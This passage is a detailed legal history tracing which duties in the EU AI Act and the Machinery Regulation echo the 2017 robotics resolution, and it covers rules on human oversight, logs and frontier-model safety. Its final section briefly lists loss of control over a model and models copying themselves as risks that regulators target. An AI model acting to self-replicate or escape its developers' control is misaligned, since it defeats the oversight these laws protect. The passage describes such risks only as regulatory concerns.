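Pagallo, a leading robot law scholar, is a better link between the field and the Act. He co-wrote the ethical framework that AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, published in 2018. Floridi and three other co-authors were members of the Expert Group. The group used the framework and cites the project in its guidelines, and the Commission derived the Act's requirements from the group's work. However, Pagallo contributed only to a list of general principles this way. AI4People took four of its five principles from medical ethics, as Parliament had done for robotics engineers, and Pagallo's legal ideas about funds and agents do not appear in the Act.

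The Expert Group published a second set of recommendations, on policy and investment, in June 2019. It supported risk-based regulation and urged legislators not to give AI systems or robots legal personality.

### From the White Paper to the 2021 proposal

Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on AI before becoming Commission president in December 2019. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy ideas for public comment. It proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI and suggested checking compliance through the conformity assessments that already existed for many products. A system would normally be high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. Health care was a risky sector, for example, but a hospital's appointment software would not normally qualify. The Commission thought some uses should always count as high-risk, including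 recruitment and identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features.

The White Paper had a companion report on safety and liability, which still had robotics in its title. By then the Commission had divided what Parliament had asked for in one directive among three projects:

- a new law on AI
- revisions of existing product-safety laws, including the one on machinery
- changes to liability law

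The Commission left liability rules until last because it wanted the AI law to supply common definitions for them. It also expected courts to consider compliance with the new requirements when deciding who was liable. This order made sense for drafting, but it meant that the plan for AI-specific liability rules could still fail after the safety law had passed, and it later did.

In October 2020, alongside its proposal on liability, Parliament voted 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions, to make a new request for a law on ethical principles for "artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies", and attached a complete draft regulation. National authorities would have assessed high-risk technologies, and developers could have applied for a European certificate of ethical compliance. Robotics was still in the title, but the draft concerned what developers and users must do to prevent harm,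 so Parliament had moved in the same direction as the Commission.

This resolution received a better response than the one in 2017, partly because von der Leyen had promised to answer such requests with legislation. Commission officials wrote in the memorandum that the draft AI Act took the resolution into account. They had considered four main options: a voluntary label, separate measures for particular sectors, binding rules for high-risk AI, and binding rules for all AI. They chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. None of the options was a liability law, because the Commission had already assigned liability to a separate project.

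The Commission's internal review board rejected the first version of the impact assessment after a meeting in December 2020 and accepted a revised one on 21 March 2021. The Commission published the proposal on 21 April 2021, together with a proposed regulation on machinery. Parliament and the Council reached agreement in December 2023, and the AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

### The Commission's reasons

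Commission officials gave a good practical reason for imposing duties before sale, which was that existing law was hard to enforce when a program made the decision. Suppose a program rejects a job applicant because people from her neighbourhood, most of whom belong to an ethnic minority, have rarely got similar jobs. EU law already bans this kind of indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it. But the applicant probably does not know that a program assessed her, and even if she does, she cannot see how it reached its decision. An inspector may not be able to find out either, because no law required the developer to keep the relevant records.

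Data protection law would not fill the gap, because it mainly binds the organisation that decides how to use personal data, in this case the employer. The developer chose the training data and is much better placed to find the fault, but may have no direct duties under that law. The same program might also assess applicants at hundreds of other companies before anyone wins a case. The Commission therefore wanted developers to test and document such systems before selling them.

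The EU treaties were another reason to choose product rules. The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it power, and it has no general power to pass laws on fundamental rights. Article 114 allows it to harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely between member states, and a regulation that sets common product requirements is a typical use of it. Several governments were considering rules or certificates of their own for AI, and fourteen had signed a paper warning that the market might fragment. The Commission added Article 16, which covers data protection, as the legal basis for limits on how police use biometric identification.

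But the legal basis does not fully explain the choice. Parliament had named Article 114 as the basis for the robotics directive it called for in 2017, and the 2024 product liability directive rests on the same article, so the Commission could have begun with liability. It began with safety because its officials were most worried about systems that harm many people, none of whom can prove it, and a right to compensation is of little use to them.

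### Where the risk categories came from

In the memorandum, officials distinguish uses of AI with unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk. The Act bans some practices in the first category, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems must meet the main requirements. Most other systems have no special duties, but a few must disclose what they are; a chatbot, for instance, must identify itself as a machine. The Act is often drawn as a pyramid with four levels because systems with this duty to disclose are given their own level.

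The best-known earlier version is the five-level pyramid that Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body, presented to the federal government in October 2019. Systems at the lowest level would need no special rules. Those at the second would be subject to measures such as transparency duties and checks after sale, and those at the third could require official approval before sale. At the fourth level, authorities might monitor a running system through a live connection, and systems at the top level should be banned.

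Commission officials knew of this scheme, since they describe it in the impact assessment, but they cite it as a sign that member states might adopt conflicting rules, not as a model. Germany's experts probably did influence the Commission. The White Paper had divided AI systems only into high-risk and the rest, and the 2021 draft added bans. Christiane Wendehorst, one of the German body's two chairs, also belonged to the Commission's liability group. But the Expert Group had also discussed practices that should not be allowed, which could explain the bans too, and the draft left out the most original German idea, live monitoring by the authorities.

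EU law already tied some requirements to the level of risk. Medical devices fall into classes with increasingly strict checks, and data protection law requires an impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to involve high risk. In June 2020 the national governments in the Council also called for a risk-based approach to AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *How has Parliament responded to the rise of artificial intelligence?* (2024) suggests that the Commission adopted this approach because Parliament had advocated it. But the White Paper appeared eight months before Parliament's resolution on ethics, so the dates do not support giving Parliament the main credit.

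Officials also wrote in the memorandum that a system's "intended purpose" determines whether it is high-risk, "in line with existing product safety legislation". The documented source of the Act's focus on use is therefore product safety law, and Bertolini and Palmerini's functional approach merely led to a similar conclusion.

### What the Commission cited

The European Commission does not mention the 2017 resolution in the memorandum's account of the political background. For that year it cites the European Council, made up of the EU's heads of state and government, which called for "a sense of urgency" about new technologies. It cites Parliament resolutions only from October 2020 onward. *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Commission published on the same day, likewise traces the policy back to the strategy of April 2018.

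The impact assessment cites the 2017 resolution in a single sentence, where the European Commission writes that Parliament had urged it to analyse the effects of "AI technologies" on matters such as ethics, liability and standards, and to legislate where necessary. This summary makes the resolution sound like a general request for AI policy and omits both robots and the civil law directive. The Commission's list of evidence for the problems it wants to solve includes Parliament's 2020 resolution on ethics but not the 2017 resolution.

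There may still be an indirect connection. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee prepared both resolutions, and the 2020 one cites the earlier one. Members who had learned about the subject from Delvaux's report could use that knowledge three years later. The report could plausibly have contributed to a general interest in regulating machines this way, but not to any particular rule in the Act.

The impact assessment's chapters on the legal background and on the risks to safety and fundamental rights mostly cite scholars from outside robot law. Officials drew on research on hiring software, predictive policing, and facial analysis systems that misjudge the gender of black women more often than that of white men. These chapters do not cite Calo, Balkin, Pagallo, Palmerini or Bertolini. Two references come closer to robot law. One is a study by SIENNA, an EU-funded ethics project, on the legal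 and human rights requirements for AI and robotics, including liability. The other is an experiment in which children, unlike adults, gave in to peer pressure from a group of robots. Officials used it to argue that AI could manipulate children. Calo might have classed this danger under social valence, but the officials took their evidence from a robotics journal.

The Commission's unit for robotics and AI commissioned the study behind the impact assessment, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Devenyi, Georgiev and de Pierrefeu, 2021). Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS, who co-wrote the study, had been a member of the Expert Group. He is a direct personal link between the group and the proposal, and nobody has shown a similar link for We Robot or RoboLaw.

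### Whether product safety suits fundamental rights

Machinery law is meant to prevent injuries, but the AI Act is also meant to prevent discrimination and other violations of fundamental rights. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, two specialists in technology law, criticised the draft in 2021 for relying on a model designed for ordinary products. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights, would decide much of what the Act meant in practice. Companies can pay engineers to attend these bodies' meetings for years, but few consumer or civil rights groups can afford to. Developers would also assess most of the listed high-risk systems themselves, and the draft gave the people affected no right to complain.

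Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, who had served on the Expert Group, later argued that the Act combines product-safety law with fundamental-rights law, and that the two do not fit together easily. Product-safety law treats risk as something engineers can measure and reduce to an acceptable level, whereas courts protect fundamental rights by asking whether a particular interference was justified.

An engineer can test whether the guard on an electric saw keeps fingers away from the blade, without knowing who will buy the saw. The developer of a hiring program cannot determine before sale whether unequal results will be lawful, because that depends on the employer and the job. A test that excludes most applicants with poor eyesight could be justified for pilots but not for accountants. In an article cited in the impact assessment, Sandra Wachter and colleagues argue that European courts' judgments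 about discrimination depend too much on context to be automated. Commission officials used the article to show that discrimination is hard to detect, but it also casts doubt on whether a technical standard could define fairness.

The Commission argues that the Act adds to existing rights rather than replacing them. The rejected applicant can still sue the employer for discrimination, and the developer's records may help her win. Many violations also begin with faults that a developer can find, such as training a facial recognition system on too few dark-skinned people. For these, testing before sale is better than waiting for victims to sue. The Commission's argument is weaker where a program works as designed but the employer uses it unfairly.

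Parliament's negotiators addressed part of the criticism. According to Parliament's research service, they secured a right to complain, a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, and an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. The final Act requires certain users, mainly public bodies, to make this assessment before using a high-risk system. These users can consider the particular use, which a developer cannot. The additions make the Act less like a pure product-safety law, but private employers generally do not have to make the assessment, and developers still check most hiring software themselves.

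### The Act in December 2026

The high-risk requirements, the core of the Act, do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It came into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the old deadline.

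| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further prohibitions |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems built into products |

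Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, gives the new dates for high-risk systems. The law firm COBALT confirms that the postponement did not change the general start date of the transparency duties, and *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (Abreu Advogados, 2026) gives the date for the two added prohibitions. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the amendment keeps the risk-based approach.

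The delay has much to do with the product-safety model, which leaves the details to standards bodies. This helped the Act pass in 2024 but made it difficult to apply on schedule. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. A company can in principle comply without a standard, but it then has to decide for itself what "robustness" or "human oversight" means for its product, and the authorities may disagree.

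The amendment also changes how the Act treats robots. The Commission originally proposed amending only the AI Act and a regulation on civil aviation, but the final text also amends the EU's machinery regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the legislators feared the AI Act and machinery law would overlap, so they moved machinery to the part of the Act that leaves AI to the rules of each sector. The Commission had planned this treatment for cars and aircraft from the start. The Act's requirements do not apply directly to such products, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes detailed rules under the sector's law. The manufacturer of the hospital's linen robot will therefore mainly have to follow machinery law, while the AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply directly to hiring software.

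## Which of the resolution's duties reappear in EU law

Commission officials cited the 2017 resolution only once in the impact assessment for the draft AI Act, but EU law now contains some version of many duties that Parliament proposed. The table compares the resolution with the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), including the July 2026 changes, and *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation. The last column names the source that the drafters of these laws are more likely to have used.

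| 2017 resolution (paragraph) | AI Act (article) | Machinery Regulation (section of Annex III) | Likelier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU register of advanced robots (2, 59(e)) | Database of high-risk systems (49, 71) | None | EU databases of regulated products |
| "Black box" recorder (12) | Automatic logs (12, 19, 26) | Record of safety-related decisions (1.2.1) | High-Level Expert Group's guidelines; vehicle and flight recorders |
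| Human control (3), kill switches (designers' licence) | Human oversight (14, 26) | Supervision and correction (1.2.1, 3.2.4) | Emergency stops in older machinery law; the same guidelines |
| Robots identifiable as robots (designers' licence) | Disclosure that a system is AI (50) | None | The same guidelines |
| Reasons for decisions (12) | Right to an explanation (86) | Robot tells operators its plans (1.1.6) | Data protection law |
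| Areas for testing robots (23) | Sandboxes and real-world tests (57 to 60a) | None | Financial regulation |
| Voluntary ethics code (11, Charter) | Voluntary codes of conduct (95) | None | The same guidelines |
| Attention to emotional attachment (3) | Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people (5) | Limits on psychological stress (1.1.6) | Consumer law |

Parliament attached no penalties to these duties. Under the AI Act, a company that breaks the rules on registration, logs, oversight or disclosure risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for banned practices is €35 million or 7 per cent. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Since July 2026, the lower maximum has also applied to some slightly larger companies, except for banned practices. The Machinery Regulation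 leaves penalties to the member states.

### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, which will replace a 2006 directive in January 2027, is the EU law that applies most directly to physical robots, although it does not call them robots. It covers any assembly of linked parts that has a drive system and at least one moving part. In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024) concludes that physical robots will normally fit this definition unless an exclusion applies. The exclusions include cars, aircraft, weapons and many household appliances. The Regulation therefore does not cover driverless cars, which Parliament considered the most urgent case in 2017, and it may not cover companion robots for the home.

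The Regulation also avoids the term "AI", referring instead to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with "varying levels of autonomy". *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by CEMA, the association of European farm machinery makers, states that the manufacturer's risk assessment must take into account how such a machine will behave after sale. The machine must also stay within a defined "task and movement space". The hospital's linen robot arguably did, since it was carrying linen along its usual corridor when it knocked the visitor down. The risk assessment requirement would have been more useful to her, because a manufacturer that lets a robot adjust its own speed can foresee that it may learn to go too fast.

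The 2006 directive assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a moving machine. The new Regulation allows machines without one but requires a supervisory function. The machine sends information and alerts to a supervisor, who can remotely stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. It must also either keep to an enclosed area or detect obstacles, depending on the risk assessment. Mahler applies this to hospitals, where a transport robot might work only in the pharmacy or laboratory wing, among trained staff, while a robot in a public corridor needs to detect people.

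Most manufacturers can check their own machines, but an independent "notified body" must assess six categories. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists these categories, which include vehicle lifts and safety components that use machine learning. Machines with such a component built in also need independent assessment, so for a machine that learns, the requirement depends on whether the learning serves a safety function. If the linen robot learns to recognise people in its path, a notified body must assess it. If it learns only routes and speeds, and a conventional laser scanner stops it before a collision, the manufacturer can probably assess it alone, even though the learned speed made the robot dangerous.

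Mahler, a law professor in Oslo, sees the Regulation as part of the EU's response to the 2017 resolution, but calls it "a limited and conservative fulfilment of that vision". Parliament had wanted rules on liability, ethics and the use of robots in homes and hospitals. The Regulation mainly covers safe design and has few rules for what happens after someone buys the machine. The comparison is fair, but it is weaker evidence that the resolution led to the Regulation, because Mahler identifies no copied wording and the EU would have had to update its 2006 machinery law anyway.

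Mahler does not think the EU should now pass the comprehensive robot law that Parliament imagined. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people cannot predict a technology's effects until it is widespread, by which time it is hard to control. He would rather see how the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act work in practice and add rules for particular settings where necessary.

He was writing in 2024, when both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation were due to apply to robot safety systems that learn. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has since moved machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable requirements. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on data, logs, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

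That list leaves out Article 26, under which deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, must assign trained people to oversee them and keep their logs. Mahler had observed that the Machinery Regulation requires robots to be supervisable but does not specify when anyone must supervise them. He expected the AI Act to supply some of the missing rules, but it will no longer do so for machinery. A hospital could therefore buy a robot with a supervisory function and assign nobody to supervise it without breaking either law. General workplace safety law still applies, and the Machinery Regulation allows member states to adopt their own rules to protect people who use machines.

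Trade unions have criticised the change. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows the driver why. Ståhl and Romani complain that workers face uncertainty until 2028, and that technical standards cannot create protection that the law does not guarantee. Other products face the same delay, because the AI Act's requirements for them also start in August 2028. The Machinery Regulation will require forklifts sold after January 2027 to record safety-related decisions, but only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance to the authorities, so the driver may still never see the record.

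### Registers and recorders

Parliament wanted an EU register that gave each advanced robot its own number, which an injured person could use to find the robot's compensation fund. The AI Act's database lists types of system rather than individual machines, and it is not linked to compensation. Providers must register most stand-alone high-risk systems on the Act's list, such as hiring software, before selling them. Public bodies must also register their use of such systems. The public can consult most of the database, but entries on policing and migration are in a restricted section.

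Robots are largely absent from the register, because the duty to register does not extend to AI that is high-risk only as part of a product. Neither the linen robot nor a surgical robot would normally appear in it. The exceptions are robots that also run software from the Act's list. Roßkopf's *Human-Centred Robotics and the EU AI Act* gives the example of a factory robot that adapts to the efficiency of the person working beside it. If the robot's software monitors and evaluates that worker, the software is high-risk in its own right, and its provider would have to register it.

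The two registers therefore share little beyond the idea of a public list. The EU already used databases to supervise other products, including medical devices, and these are a more likely model for the later register. EU aviation law comes closer to what Parliament wanted, since it requires many drone operators to register and display their registration number on the aircraft. In 2017 Parliament asked the Commission to examine drone identification, but aviation regulators were already working on it.

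The black box has a clearer connection with robot law. Bertolini and Palmerini recommended black boxes for care robots in their 2014 paper for the Legal Affairs Committee. Three years later, the European Parliament wanted advanced robots to record everything they did and the reasoning behind their decisions. The committee very probably took the idea from the paper it had commissioned.

The AI Act requires less than the resolution. A high-risk system must automatically record events that help identify risks and monitor its operation. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Machinery Regulation is narrower in scope but closer to Parliament's wording. As Mahler points out, it requires data on the safety-related decision-making process, where the AI Act requires "events", and it requires the data to be kept for one year. An event log for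 the linen robot might show only that it braked at 8.14 p.m., while a record of its decisions might also show that it had classed the corridor as empty and chosen its speed accordingly.

No document connects Parliament's black box with either law. The Commission derived the AI Act's requirements from guidelines in which the High-Level Expert Group asked developers to make systems traceable. Aircraft already carried recorders, and in 2019 the EU decided to require them in new cars. Robot law scholars probably influenced the resolution on this point, but there is no good evidence that their influence extended beyond it.

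### Human control and the stop button

The resolution calls for human control over intelligent machines "at all times", and under its licence for designers, they should build in obvious kill switches. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, and stop it with a button or a similar procedure. Deployers of systems that remain directly under the Act must assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority.

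The AI Act requires human oversight, but not control at all times. How much oversight it requires depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and a human does not generally have to approve each action. In 2017 Parliament insisted that a surgeon must always make the final decision about treatment by a surgical robot. The Act has a comparable rule only for identifying people by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

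Article 14 describes stopping more precisely than the resolution does. It requires the system to halt "in a safe state", which is not always the same as switching it off. If a care robot has lifted a patient halfway out of bed, cutting the power might make it drop her. A safe stop would hold her in place or lower her gently.

The AI Act's stop button more likely came from machinery law than from Parliament's resolution. The 2006 Machinery Directive already required most machines to have an emergency stop that was easy to see and reach, and that ended the dangerous movement without creating new risks. Its 1989 predecessor had a similar rule, at a time when hardly any lawyers were writing about robots. The broader duty of oversight came through the High-Level Expert Group, whose first requirement was "human agency and oversight". Parliament may still have helped make human control a popular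 demand in Brussels.

### Telling people about the machine and its decisions

According to the licence for designers, people should be able to recognise a robot as a robot. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems, whether high-risk or not, to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with one, unless this is obvious. The duty matters much more for a chatbot or an AI voice on the telephone than for a linen cart on wheels, which is obviously a machine. Parliament's definition of a smart robot excluded chatbots and telephone voices because they have no body.

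The licence appears to borrow from five principles of robotics that a group of British researchers, including Joanna Bryson and the internet lawyer Lilian Edwards, drew up in 2010 at a meeting organised by two research councils. One principle is that robots are products and that designers should use "processes which assure their safety and security". The licence uses the same phrase, with "ensure" in place of "assure". Another is that a robot's machine nature should be transparent and that designers should not deceive vulnerable users. Whoever drafted the licence very probably knew these principles, so here too researchers influenced the resolution.

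The link from the resolution to Article 50 is much weaker. The Commission was working from guidelines in which the High-Level Expert Group had written that people have a right to know they are interacting with an AI system. Some of the group's members may have known the British principles or Parliament's Charter, but the idea was common by 2019. California had passed a law on undisclosed bots in 2018.

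Parliament also wanted people to be able to get the reasons for any AI-assisted decision that substantially affects someone's life, and wanted the system's computations to be put in a form humans can understand. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions based on most of the listed high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or rights. For example, a rejected job applicant could ask what part the hiring program played and what the main elements of the decision were.

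The employer would not have to explain the program's computations, which may be impossible for a large neural network. Article 86 is therefore more realistic than the resolution, but it also covers fewer decisions. The Act's list of fines omits Article 86, so national law mostly determines the penalties. In July 2026, the European Union partly closed this gap by allowing the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises certain AI systems directly, to fine the companies it supervises for breaking any applicable provision.

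Data protection law is the most likely source of this right. A 1995 directive entitled people to learn the logic involved in certain automated decisions about them. The General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2016, kept that entitlement and restricts fully automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure had used her data. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Parliament's negotiators secured the right in Article 86, but they had this older law to build on as well as Parliament's own resolution.

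Unlike the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to tell its operators what it is going to do and why, and to respond appropriately to other people, for example with words or gestures. Mahler compares this with Parliament's wish for robots to be predictable. An announcement that the linen robot was about to turn the corner would have helped the visitor more than an explanation afterwards, but the rule requires such announcements only for operators.

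### Tests outside the laboratory

In 2017 Parliament said that testing robots in real settings was essential for discovering their risks. It asked the Commission for uniform criteria that member states could use to choose areas where experiments were allowed. The AI Act instead provides for regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Every member state must have a sandbox in operation, alone or jointly with other member states, by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act first required.

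Companies can also test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. They need an approved plan and, as a rule, the informed consent of the people involved. A test may last six months and can be extended once for another six. The original Act allowed such tests only for the listed stand-alone systems, which left out most robots.

The amendment of July 2026 came closer to Parliament's request. A new Article 60a lets member states authorise real-world tests of AI in machinery, cars and other products governed by their own sector's rules. The company and the authority must agree on a plan, and the bodies responsible for roads and other public infrastructure must cooperate. But each country decides whether to allow such tests and writes its own framework, within limits set by the Act. Parliament had wanted the same criteria everywhere, so that a manufacturer could plan trials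 in several countries at once.

Robot law scholars had long been interested in test zones. RoboLaw's researchers described the one in Fukuoka, Japan, and Pagallo recommended similar experiments. The word "sandbox" came into regulation from finance. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox for new financial services in 2016, and other countries soon copied it. The Act's sandboxes follow the British model, in which the authority supervises a particular company's project, whereas the Japanese model sets aside a place. Article 60a is a little more like the Japanese zones, but the legislators explained it as a way to check that products meet the Act's requirements. They cited neither Parliament's resolution nor the scholarship.

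### Ethics codes and emotional attachment

Parliament's ethics code for robotics engineers was voluntary. Article 95 of the AI Act also relies on voluntary codes, which the AI Office and member states must encourage. A company whose system is not high-risk can promise to follow some of the high-risk requirements or to pursue aims such as accessibility and lower energy use, but no one can be fined under the Act just for declining to sign.

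Parliament wrote its code for engineers as members of a profession, while the Act's codes are for organisations and concern their systems. Article 95 refers to the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines, so the link between the Act's codes and those guidelines is documented. The codes resemble Parliament's Charter only in being voluntary.

The resolution also asked for special attention to emotional bonds between people and robots, particularly for children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The AI Act has no specific rule on such bonds, but Article 5 bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

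Suppose a companion robot tells a lonely widower that it will miss him unless he renews an expensive subscription. If he spends his savings on it, the seller may well have broken Article 5. If he merely stops seeing his friends because the robot is easier company, the seller probably has not broken it, since it may have exploited nothing and significant harm would be hard to prove. Yet Parliament was worried about something close to this gradual withdrawal. Ning and Ding similarly complain that the Act puts a robot comforting a grieving child in the same category as a program recommending videos. They cite research in which people became attached to social robots within weeks, and say that taking the robots away can cause measurable distress.

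The Machinery Regulation does little for people who grow fond of a robot. It requires manufacturers to minimise the psychological stress that a machine causes its operator, a duty aimed at people who find a robot tiring or frightening. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work is also relevant to robots that read people's feelings. According to Roßkopf, a factory robot may detect a worker's fatigue to prevent an accident, but the employer may not reuse the result to judge performance.

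EU consumer law has protected people who are vulnerable because of age or infirmity from unfair selling since 2005. It is a more plausible model for Article 5 than one sentence in the resolution. Commission officials cited the experiment in which robots put pressure on children, but not Parliament's concern about attachment.

### Proposals that found no place

EU law requires companies to show that their products are safe, but it does not require robot designers or users to hold licences. Parliament's requirement that an ethics committee give a favourable opinion before any real-world test did not become a general rule either. The nearest equivalent to a user's licence was the AI Act's duty to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, which the amendment of July 2026 weakened. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not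 guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Only parts of the Charter's principle of reversibility reappear in EU law. When the Commission decides which machines need stricter checks, it must consider whether the harm they cause is reversible, whereas the Charter concerned a robot's ability to undo its own actions. The AI Act comes closer in its rules on real-world tests, which require that people can reverse or disregard a system's decisions. But Article 60a omits this condition for machinery and other products under sector rules. The omission is understandable, because a collision cannot be undone as a refused loan can, but it means the condition does not apply to the machines Parliament had in mind. The legislators could have required such robots to take reversible actions where possible, for example by slowing down when their sensor readings are uncertain.

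Parliament also wanted source code, input data and construction details to be available when needed to investigate accidents, but it did not specify who should have access. Under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, authorities can demand source code if they need it to check compliance. Injured people have no such right and must go through a court. The 2024 product liability directive lets a judge order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include code, once the claimant has presented a plausible case. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge has to protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective.

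For a learning robot, this may be more useful than Parliament's proposal. The Machinery Regulation defines source code as the installed software in a form that humans can understand. What the linen robot learned about the corridor is stored as numbers that no engineer can read that way, so its code would show how it learned but not why it sped up. The visitor's lawyer should instead ask for the logs and the record of the robot's decisions, and ask soon, because the visitor has three years to sue but the law may let the manufacturer delete the record after one year. A manufacturer can disclose only what it still has, and the directive contains no general rule that missing logs count against it, as the Commission's liability experts proposed in 2019.

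## What robot law contributed to rules for the most capable AI models

Since 2023 legislators have also written rules against harm much larger than the visitor's broken hip, such as a general-purpose AI model helping someone make a biological weapon, or a developer losing control of its model. These rules apply to the model itself, before anyone has built it into a robot or a hiring program. Robot law scholars had proposed specialist regulators for intelligent machines years earlier, but they had written very little about disasters on this scale.

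### What the rules require

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no chapter on the most capable AI models. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins report in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 surprised European policymakers and led to significant changes. Under the final Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must document them and publish a summary of their training material, with some exemptions for open models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to Chun and colleagues, this threshold was reportedly a compromise between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. Providers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

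A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework stating which risks it will accept and what it will do before a model reaches them. It must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. It sends the AI Office a report on each model before release, normally has outside experts test the model, and reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

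California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a similar framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter normal deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028, the first in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

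The American laws mostly let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Margot Kaminski, a law professor who took part in We Robot in 2016, has criticised AI law more generally for relying on this kind of light regulation. In *The Developing Law of AI*, she objects that lawmakers who take this approach try to improve a technology without first asking whether anyone should use it. Publishing a framework does at least let outsiders check whether the developer follows it, but a developer with low standards can comply with these laws by describing those standards accurately.

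### Where these rules came from

Companies wrote the first safety frameworks. In September 2023 the AI developer Anthropic published a policy that required stricter precautions for models with more dangerous capabilities. The policy was loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks. SB 53 made this a legal requirement for the largest developers.

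In SB 53, California's legislators also cited a report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice on the most capable models. The experts argued for transparency partly by pointing to tobacco and oil companies, which had known more about the dangers of their products than they told the public.

Copied wording is the best evidence of where the AI Act's rules for these models came from. The Act's preamble lists the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'", a phrase that the G7 group of rich democracies had used in its October 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. The preamble credits international approaches with identifying the risks it lists. AI safety researchers had worried about self-copying programs for years, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned prominently about these dangers, helped lead the drafting of the Act's code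 of practice.

Older industries supplied some of the vocabulary and methods. "Systemic risk" is a term from finance, where the failure of one bank can bring down others. Airlines have long reported incidents so that investigators can find a fault before it causes a crash. The code of practice asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", an idea that bank supervisors also use and that the nuclear industry has called "safety culture" since the Chernobyl accident. Nobody has produced similar evidence that the drafters took any of these duties from robot law.

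One person, Marietje Schaake, was involved in both the 2017 resolution and the code. She was one of the members who tried to delete the draft resolution's warning about losing control of AI, and she later chaired one of the groups that wrote the code's safety chapter. This is evidence that few people work on technology policy in Brussels, but hardly evidence that robot law influenced the code, since the code addresses a worry she had wanted to leave out of the resolution.

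### A regulator for robots

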